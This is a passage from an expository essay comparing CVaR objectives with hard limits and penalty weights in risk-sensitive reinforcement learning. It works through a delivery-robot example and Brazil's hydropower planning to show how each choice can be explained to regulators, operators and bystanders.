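A single figure for everyone can also mislead an applicant who wants to know her own risk, so she needs a figure for people in her position. In a second dataset, on incomes, plans with no weight on risk had an average VaR of 5.70 for women and 4.30 for men. A weight of 0.5 lowered both figures but widened the gap from 1.40 to 1.59. The actions had the same costs and chances of success for both groups, so the gap came from the underlying model's decisions.

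### Judgement and evidence

All of these comparisons are the judgement of people who work with risk measures. Wang and Chapman did not test their ranking on anyone, and Wu and colleagues evaluated their plans in simulation, without asking applicants how they understood the sentences. Gagne and Dayan's gambling task doesn't show whether people understand CVaR either, because nobody asked the participants to interpret one, and a person can behave as if maximising CVaR without understanding it.

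An operator can test the wording on readers. Half could be given "an accident rate of 0.4%" and the other half "4 accidents per 1,000 deliveries". The operator would then ask both halves how many accidents they expect in 5,000 deliveries and whether a batch of 1,000 could include six. For the CVaR limit, the operator could ask whether a delivery can return less than 50. A delivery can, so if most readers say no, they have misunderstood the limit and the wording needs to change. The readers should come from the group that has to accept the system, because a finance director who has worked with VaR for years may understand wording that most pedestrians would misread.

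### Reservoirs in Brazil

Brazil's power planners have had to explain a CVaR objective to a whole industry. Most of the system's flexibility comes from hydropower, and every month the planners decide how much water to use and how much to save by running thermal plants. Saving water raises costs now, but running out later means power cuts.

The official planning program, NEWAVE, covers five years. According to *Impact of environmental constraints in hydrothermal energy planning* (2023), it uses stochastic dual dynamic programming, which approximates future costs by working backwards over sampled river flows. This is stochastic optimisation with a known model, not reinforcement learning by trial and error, but the choice between an objective and a limit is the same.

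CPAMP's *Desenvolvimento, implementação e testes de validação das metodologias para internalização de mecanismos* (2013), an official report by the commission that oversees the sector's computer models, describes how the planners adopted a "risk-aversion curve" after electricity rationing in 2001. The curve set a minimum level of stored water for each month and region, with a penalty for falling below it. A fixed penalty pushed marginal costs up sharply in tests, so from 2004 the planners used one that the program adjusted as it ran. The curve eventually proved too weak a signal. The grid operator was running extra thermal plants for security outside the program's plan. Their output did not count in the market price, but it did fill the reservoirs, which could push later prices artificially low.

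In March 2013, the national energy council ordered new methods for handling risk inside the planning programs. CEPEL (2016), the research centre that develops NEWAVE, confirms that they were meant to replace the curve. The commission compared two candidates. One was a "risk-aversion surface", a more accurate set of minimum storage levels that accounted for transfers between regions. The other kept the constraints and changed the objective to a mix of the mean and the CVaR of the cost of thermal generation and power cuts, weighted 1 − λ and λ respectively.

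About 60 technical staff from five organisations tested the candidates. One of their main criteria was the extra cost of thermal generation per unit of reduction in the cost of shortages. CVaR with α = 50% and λ = 25% did best on two monthly operating plans and three ten-year plans, while a version of the surface did best on a case from an energy auction. CPAMP concluded that both methods performed well and recommended CVaR, citing the balance between security and cost. Its listed criteria ranged from reservoir levels to computing time but did not include ease of explanation, so Brazil's choice is not evidence that CVaR was easier to explain than a minimum level.

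The energy traders' association Abraceel (2016) dates the introduction of CVaR to 2013, and the trade publication CanalEnergia (2014) reported that CVaR had eliminated the curve.

For a single month, this setting weights scenarios in the costlier half at 0.75 + 0.25/0.5 = 1.25 times their probability and the rest at 0.75 times. The operator could therefore say, "We plan as though the costlier half of next month's scenarios were 25% more likely than they are."

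This description is not accurate over several years. The commission warned that α does not refer to the worst 50% of scenarios for the whole planning period, because the program applies it again at each stage. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz accordingly list a 2015 study of this planning problem as an application of nested CVaR. The program weights a run of twelve months that all fall in the costlier half at about 15 times its probability (1.25¹²). If the planners had applied the same mix once, to the total cost, no scenario would be weighted at more than 1.25 times its probability. A stakeholder who knows only that α is 50% and λ is 25% would probably greatly underestimate how cautious the plan is about long droughts.

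People in the industry also wanted to know about particular prices. In the commission's simulation of 2011 and 2012, CVaR raised the marginal cost of electricity by 50 to 150 reais per megawatt-hour in most weeks. When prices were high in 2014, Barroso, a director at the consultancy PSR, told CanalEnergia that prices in some weeks would have been even higher without CVaR, because the reservoirs would have been below the old curve. Checking that claim requires a second calculation under the old rules, with the reservoir levels those rules would have produced, because the objective alone doesn't provide that comparison.

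The level of caution remains open to argument. In 2016 the energy ministry held a public consultation on the parameters, and Abraceel argued that they should match how operators run the system. CT PMO/PLD (2026), a technical committee for the sector, reports that CVaR, the tail measure in the planners' objective, is still in use, now together with a minimum operating volume for the reservoirs. It also reports on a review of the settings for January 2027.

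Brazil also uses CVaR as a limit when it plans new power plants. In *Novos Critérios de Garantia de Suprimento*, a set of questions and answers for the industry, the energy ministry introduces the idea of a supply criterion by describing drivers who refuel at different points, some at half a tank and others only on reserve. This illustrates a minimum reservoir level well but doesn't explain CVaR. The ministry explains that with a graph of a cumulative distribution.

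The criterion used until 2019 limited the probability of insufficient supply to 5% in any region. One of the new criteria limits the CVaR of unserved energy at α = 1% to 5% of demand. To check this limit for one year of the ten-year plan, planners pool the 12 months from each of 2,000 simulated scenarios and take the worst 240 of the 24,000 monthly values. The average shortage in those 240 months must not exceed 5% of demand.

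The ministry prefers CVaR because it accounts for how large shortages are as well as how likely they are. A listener could still think the limit means no month will be short by more than 5%. But a plan with a 20% shortage in 60 of the simulated months and none in the rest meets the limit exactly, whether those months are scattered or make up five full years.

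## Whether constraints are easier to justify to stakeholders

Several researchers argue that a limit is easier to defend than a weight in an objective. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) calls constraints "a more natural way of quantifying safety requirements", and Roy and colleagues describe them as a more intuitive way for people to specify behaviour. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the fullest case in *Position*, arguing that a designer should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements and keep penalties for preferences.

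No published study appears to have tested the two formulations against each other with stakeholders. Roy and colleagues measured how well video game characters behaved, and Ramirez and colleagues measured how closely trained models met a target, but neither group asked regulators or the public which formulation was easier to understand or accept. For now, the claim that constraints are easier to justify rests on arguments, each of which faces a serious objection.

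### The case for a limit

A limit of four accidents per 1,000 deliveries is in units that anyone can count, and it keeps its meaning if the designer rescales the reward. A penalty weight does not. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none landed on the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then stated the 70% as a constraint and let a Lagrangian method adjust the weight. This reached the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. (They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.)

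But the units are only natural if the cost counts something people recognise. In Safe RLHF the cost is a score from a learned model, so a limit on it depends on what that model has learned to score as harmful. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock, and a reply that suggests calling a locksmith. They label the reply safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their own model scored it 0.05. Two companies with different cost models could therefore both report meeting a harm limit and still allow very different responses.

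Penalties can have natural units too. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone start by requiring all costs to be in money, so that the numbers have a tangible meaning. An operator who says "we count each accident as a loss of 1,880" is using a familiar unit, but a listener still can't tell how many accidents to expect, because that also depends on the robot and the streets. A limit of "at most four per 1,000" gives the listener that information, provided the robot meets it.

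A published limit can also be traced to whoever set it. A city council can write it into a permit, and a journalist can compare it with the accident rate of human couriers or the limit in the next city. Ramirez and colleagues argue that people can check, report and contest a stated level, and that relaxing it is a visible change. An engineer who lowers a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. In one of their examples, a language model that should never give unsafe responses ends up giving a few because this makes it slightly more helpful, although nobody ever stated that trade-off.

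An operator could also publish the penalty weight, though few outsiders could work out its effect. A more serious objection is that whoever sets the limit may not be the one who defines its terms. If the operator decides that a collision below walking pace is not an accident, the accident rate falls even though the robot drives the same way. The council can prevent this by defining "accident" in the permit, as it would also have to do for a penalty.

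Ramirez and colleagues also point out that a stated level is a claim that is either true or false. The obvious objection is that a regulator doesn't need constrained training to have such a claim. It can require at most four accidents per 1,000 deliveries from every robot, however the designer trained it, and apply the same test to all.

A constrained method aims for the required level during training, which saves work. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find a penalty weight that would remove half of a neural network's connections, whereas a constrained method can reach that level in one. This matters a lot to engineers, but stakeholders benefit mostly from having a published pass mark, which an operator can provide with any training method.

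Limits also let several parties state their requirements without agreeing on a common scale. The council might set a maximum accident rate and a residents' group a maximum noise level. With weights, somebody has to decide how many decibels are as bad as one accident.

However, the limits may conflict. Suppose the robot's investors demand a mean return of at least 105 while the council insists on an accident rate of at most 0.4%. To earn 105, the robot would have to use Fast for 57% of deliveries, which gives an accident rate of 0.57%, so no mixture of Fast and Steady satisfies both. Each party also has a reason to ask for a strict limit if the burden of meeting it falls on somebody else. This can lead to an agent like Roy and colleagues' game character, which met five limits but failed at its task.

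But the constraint at least makes the conflict visible. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that no solution can meet the limit. A weighted sum would have produced a compromise, and the investors and the council might not have noticed that neither got what they asked for.

The last argument for limits is that the multiplier gives the return lost per accident prevented, which is 880 for the robot. In practice, its value after training may be unusable, because it can keep oscillating and some algorithms rescale it. It also means little to a council unless the reward is in money. An engineer can instead train under two limits and compare the results. With a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.4%, for example, the operator would earn 4,400 more over 5,000 deliveries and have five more accidents. The engineer can make this comparison between any two policies,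 including ones trained without a limit.

### The case against a limit

A limit can be as arbitrary as a weight. The council may have no better reason to set the limit at four accidents per 1,000 than at three or five. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a hard limit may draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants. For example, a robot with 3.9 accidents per 1,000 passes and one with 4.1 fails, although pedestrians could not notice the difference.

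*ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should "simply aim to have a better reward function" instead of specifying a separate cost. Its method estimates a penalty that leads the agent to minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so nobody has to choose a weight or a limit. But the agent then always puts safety first, so the delivery robot would never use Fast, however rare its accidents were. If every available policy had some accidents, even the lowest achievable rate might be more than the council would accept, and nobody would know that without first deciding what rate is acceptable. The council's limit may be arbitrary, but residents can see it and argue for a different one.

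An expected-cost limit also sounds like a guarantee, although it only limits the average. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that an autonomous car's *average* behaviour is not to crash. Pandit and colleagues call their method "certifiable" and describe harmlessness as non-negotiable, but they explain that they enforce safety in expectation, not for each response. Their theorem guarantees that average harm exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards can be negative, the argument needs twice that weight. A small ε therefore requires a very large weight, and in practice they use a moderate one.

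This objection isn't a reason to prefer a CVaR objective, though, since listeners can misread that too.

A more awkward problem is that the agent gains nothing by reducing accidents below the limit. Suppose new brakes halve Fast's accident rate, to 0.5%. With a limit of 0.4%, the robot can now use Fast for 80% of deliveries instead of 40%. Its mean return rises from 103.5 to 111.5, but its accident rate stays at 0.4%, so the brakes benefit the operator without making pedestrians any safer.

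For an engineer, this is how a constraint is supposed to work. Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties because they can "over-satisfy" a requirement and so reduce performance. A council that wants a share of the benefit has to lower the limit after each improvement. Adding a penalty for every accident below the limit wouldn't help much here, because with the new brakes a penalty under 2,880 would change nothing and a larger one would rule out Fast.

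The best policy under a constraint may also choose actions at random, which *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls "just too hard to sell" in many applications, from websites to autonomous driving. Engineers can make the random choices reproducible by controlling the random number generator, but that doesn't make them easier to justify.

A designer can avoid this by always using Steady, which lowers the return slightly. A CVaR objective doesn't require randomising. For any fixed threshold, including the best one, Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression is an ordinary mean, so some policy that never randomises maximises it.

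A limit on how often an event happens doesn't reflect how severe it is. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events, such as hitting an obstacle, but not for costs that cover a range. To account for severity, the designer can set separate limits for scrapes and injuries, or limit CVaR.

In Wang and Chapman's storm drain example, if the largest floods get larger, the city needs more capacity to keep the average discharge in the worst 1% of cases below a limit, but not to meet a rule on how often the discharge exceeds a given volume.

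Finally, a robot trained under a limit may not meet it, though a listener may assume that it does. *ROSARL* reports that earlier methods often violated their safety constraints. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested agents with a safety filter, a component that checks each action and changes it if it is unsafe. With the filter, the agents violated no constraints in evaluation. When the researchers removed it, every approach they tested violated the constraints, even when training had penalised actions that the filter had to correct. An operator who described only the training would leave out the component that kept the agents safe.

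Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness, since a model that behaves well on its training data may not on new data. Penalties can also fail before the model is used on new data. In a gridworld test in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), the agent both earned high rewards and satisfied the constraint only when the penalty weight was appropriate.

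### One rule for ranking every policy

A limit ranks the policies that meet it by mean return but does not rank those that fail. With a limit of 0.4%, Fast and Reckless both fail, so neither ranks above the other, even though accidents under Reckless are four times as frequent and ten times as costly as those under Fast.

A CVaR objective ranks all the policies by the same rule. At α = 5%, Steady scores 100, the 40% mixture 12, Fast −104 and Reckless −7,975. If the robot can't use Steady, the designer already knows that the 40% mixture is next best. Making a policy's worst deliveries less bad always raises its score, however high the score already is.

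Majumdar and Pavone offer a way to explain such a score to a regulator. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the mean cost, and an extremely cautious one for the worst possible cost. A deposit based on CVaR is between the two.

They propose that any sensible deposit should satisfy the four coherence axioms and two more:

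- Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, perhaps because both have the same software fault, the deposit for the pair is the sum of the separate deposits.
- Law invariance: if two tasks have the same distribution of costs, they require the same deposit.

CVaR satisfies all six, but a bystander could reasonably dispute law invariance, because an operator that replaces the random draw with a fixed list of addresses pays the same deposit even though the same homes now bear all the risk. A separate limit for each street would distinguish the two cases.

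The single rule also contains choices that somebody has to justify, including α and the return assigned to an accident. A regulator can't judge whether a robot is safe enough from its score without setting a minimum, which turns the objective into a constraint on CVaR.

The public can also lose the benefit of a safety improvement under CVaR, even though CVaR counts every improvement in the tail. If better brakes cut Fast's accident rate to 0.08%, its CVaR at the 5% level rises to 102. An agent that maximises CVaR then switches from Steady to Fast, and a robot that had no accidents starts to have one in every 1,250 deliveries.

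### Is the difference only presentation?

Someone could object that the difference between a limit and a penalty is only wording, because Lagrangian algorithms turn one into the other. If a limit of 0.4% corresponds to an extra penalty of 880 per accident, it may seem not to matter which number an operator quotes.

Ramirez and colleagues show that a solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one if the problem is convex and the designer knows the right weights. The zero duality gap gives a similar result for policies that can randomise, though all of the robot's mixtures have the same penalised score at a penalty of 880.

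Pandit and colleagues avoid the tie by charging only for harm above the limit. For the robot, the objective becomes

$$E[R] - \lambda \max\{0,\; E[C] - 0.004\},$$

where C counts accidents. With λ = 900, using Fast more often raises the score until the accident rate reaches 0.4% and lowers it after that, so the best policy is exactly the 40% mixture. This penalty does reproduce the constraint, but only because the formula contains the limit of 0.004, which somebody had to choose.

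Without convexity, the correspondence can fail. Ramirez and colleagues consider minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, a curve that bends downwards over the whole range, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, it is at 0, which is stricter than necessary. No value of c gives π/6, but a Lagrangian method with damped multiplier updates found the constrained solution at every limit they tested.

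If the limit applied to the mean, an agent that could randomise would do better than π/6. Choosing each end half the time gives a mean of 0.5 for both sin x and cos x, whereas cos(π/6) is about 0.87. Randomising therefore restores the duality result, but random choices are hard to explain.

Even where a limit and a penalty agree, they agree only for one set of conditions. The table shows the expected number of accidents in 5,000 deliveries as better brakes reduce Fast's accident rate:

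| Rule | Fast at 1% | Fast at 0.5% | Fast at 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.4% | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Extra penalty of 900 for every accident | 0 | 25 | 4 |
| Extra penalty of 900 only above 0.4% | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| Highest CVaR, α = 5% | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the original brakes, a penalty of 900 is high enough to keep the robot within the accident limit. When Fast's accident rate falls to 0.5%, the penalty needed rises to 2,880. If the penalty stays at 900, the robot uses Fast all the time and has more accidents than the limit allows. Enforcing the limit directly keeps the accident rate down by letting the penalty change as needed.

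The equivalence also leaves out who chooses the number. A council can set a limit by deciding how many accidents it will accept, but to set a penalty with the same effect, it would need to know the returns and accident rates of the available policies, which usually only the engineers know. In practice an engineer would therefore set the penalty and so decide, perhaps without realising it, how many accidents the city has. A Lagrangian algorithm leaves this decision with the council, because it calculates the penalty from the council's limit.

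### One permit and three stakeholders

Suppose a city is considering a permit for 5,000 deliveries a year, with the original brakes. One proposal is to limit the accident rate to 0.4%, and the other is to maximise CVaR at α = 5%:

| | Limit of 0.4% | Highest CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fast for 40% of deliveries, Steady for the rest | Always Steady |
| Expected accidents per year | 20 | 0 |
| Expected total return per year | 517,600 | 500,000 |
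| Average of the worst 5% of deliveries | 12 | 100 |

The second proposal is safer because of the numbers chosen, not because it is an objective. A limit of zero accidents would also lead to Steady, and maximising CVaR at α = 60% would lead to Fast, with 50 accidents a year.

**The regulator** needs a condition it can enforce. It can write "at most four accidents per 1,000 deliveries" into the permit without knowing how the robot works. But it shouldn't withdraw the permit at the 21st accident in a year, because a robot with an accident rate of exactly 0.4% has more than 20 accidents in about 44% of years. If it waits for the 29th, it will wrongly withdraw that robot's permit in only about 3% of years. It will almost always catch a robot that uses Fast every time, but it will catch one with an accident rate of 0.5% only about a quarter of the time.

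"Maximise CVaR" is much harder to enforce, because the regulator would have to show that a better policy was available. The regulator could instead use CVaR to set a deposit, as the agency does in Majumdar and Pavone's example. In the worst 5% of years, the robot in the first proposal averages about 30 accidents a year. If each accident costs 1,000 to settle, the deposit would be about 30,000, compared with 20,000 if the regulator used the mean. If the regulator lowered the deposit for safer robots, the operator would have a reason to stay below the limit. A deposit works less well for injuries, since people may not accept a price for them.

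**The operator** would earn 17,600 more per year under the limit, or 880 for each extra accident. It could also tell its critics that the council chose the limit. After an accident, however, it would have to explain why the robot was using Fast, and the best policy under the limit chooses Fast by a random draw. With the CVaR objective, it could say of every delivery that no available policy has a better average over its worst 5% of deliveries. Investors might ask why the company gives up 17,600 a year that a permit would allow it to earn. To answer honestly, the company would have to mention the 20 extra accidents as well as the formula.

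**A bystander** who lives on a street with 50 deliveries a year faces about an 18% chance each year of at least one accident on those deliveries under the limit. If the operator replaces the random draw with a fixed list of addresses, the chance rises to 39% on a street where the robot always uses Fast and falls to zero on a street where it never does. The city-wide accident rate is 0.4% in both cases, so she would do better to ask for a limit on her own street. The CVaR of the return doesn't measure her risk either, because the −1,000 for an accident is the operator's figure and may not reflect what an injury would mean to her.

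She would probably prefer the second proposal, since it leads to no accidents. But it doesn't guarantee that this will continue. If the operator later installs the brakes that cut Fast's accident rate to 0.08%, the same objective will select Fast, and the chance of an accident on her street will rise from zero to about 4% a year without the operator breaking any rule. A limit of zero accidents would forbid that switch, although no finite test could prove that a robot meets such a limit.
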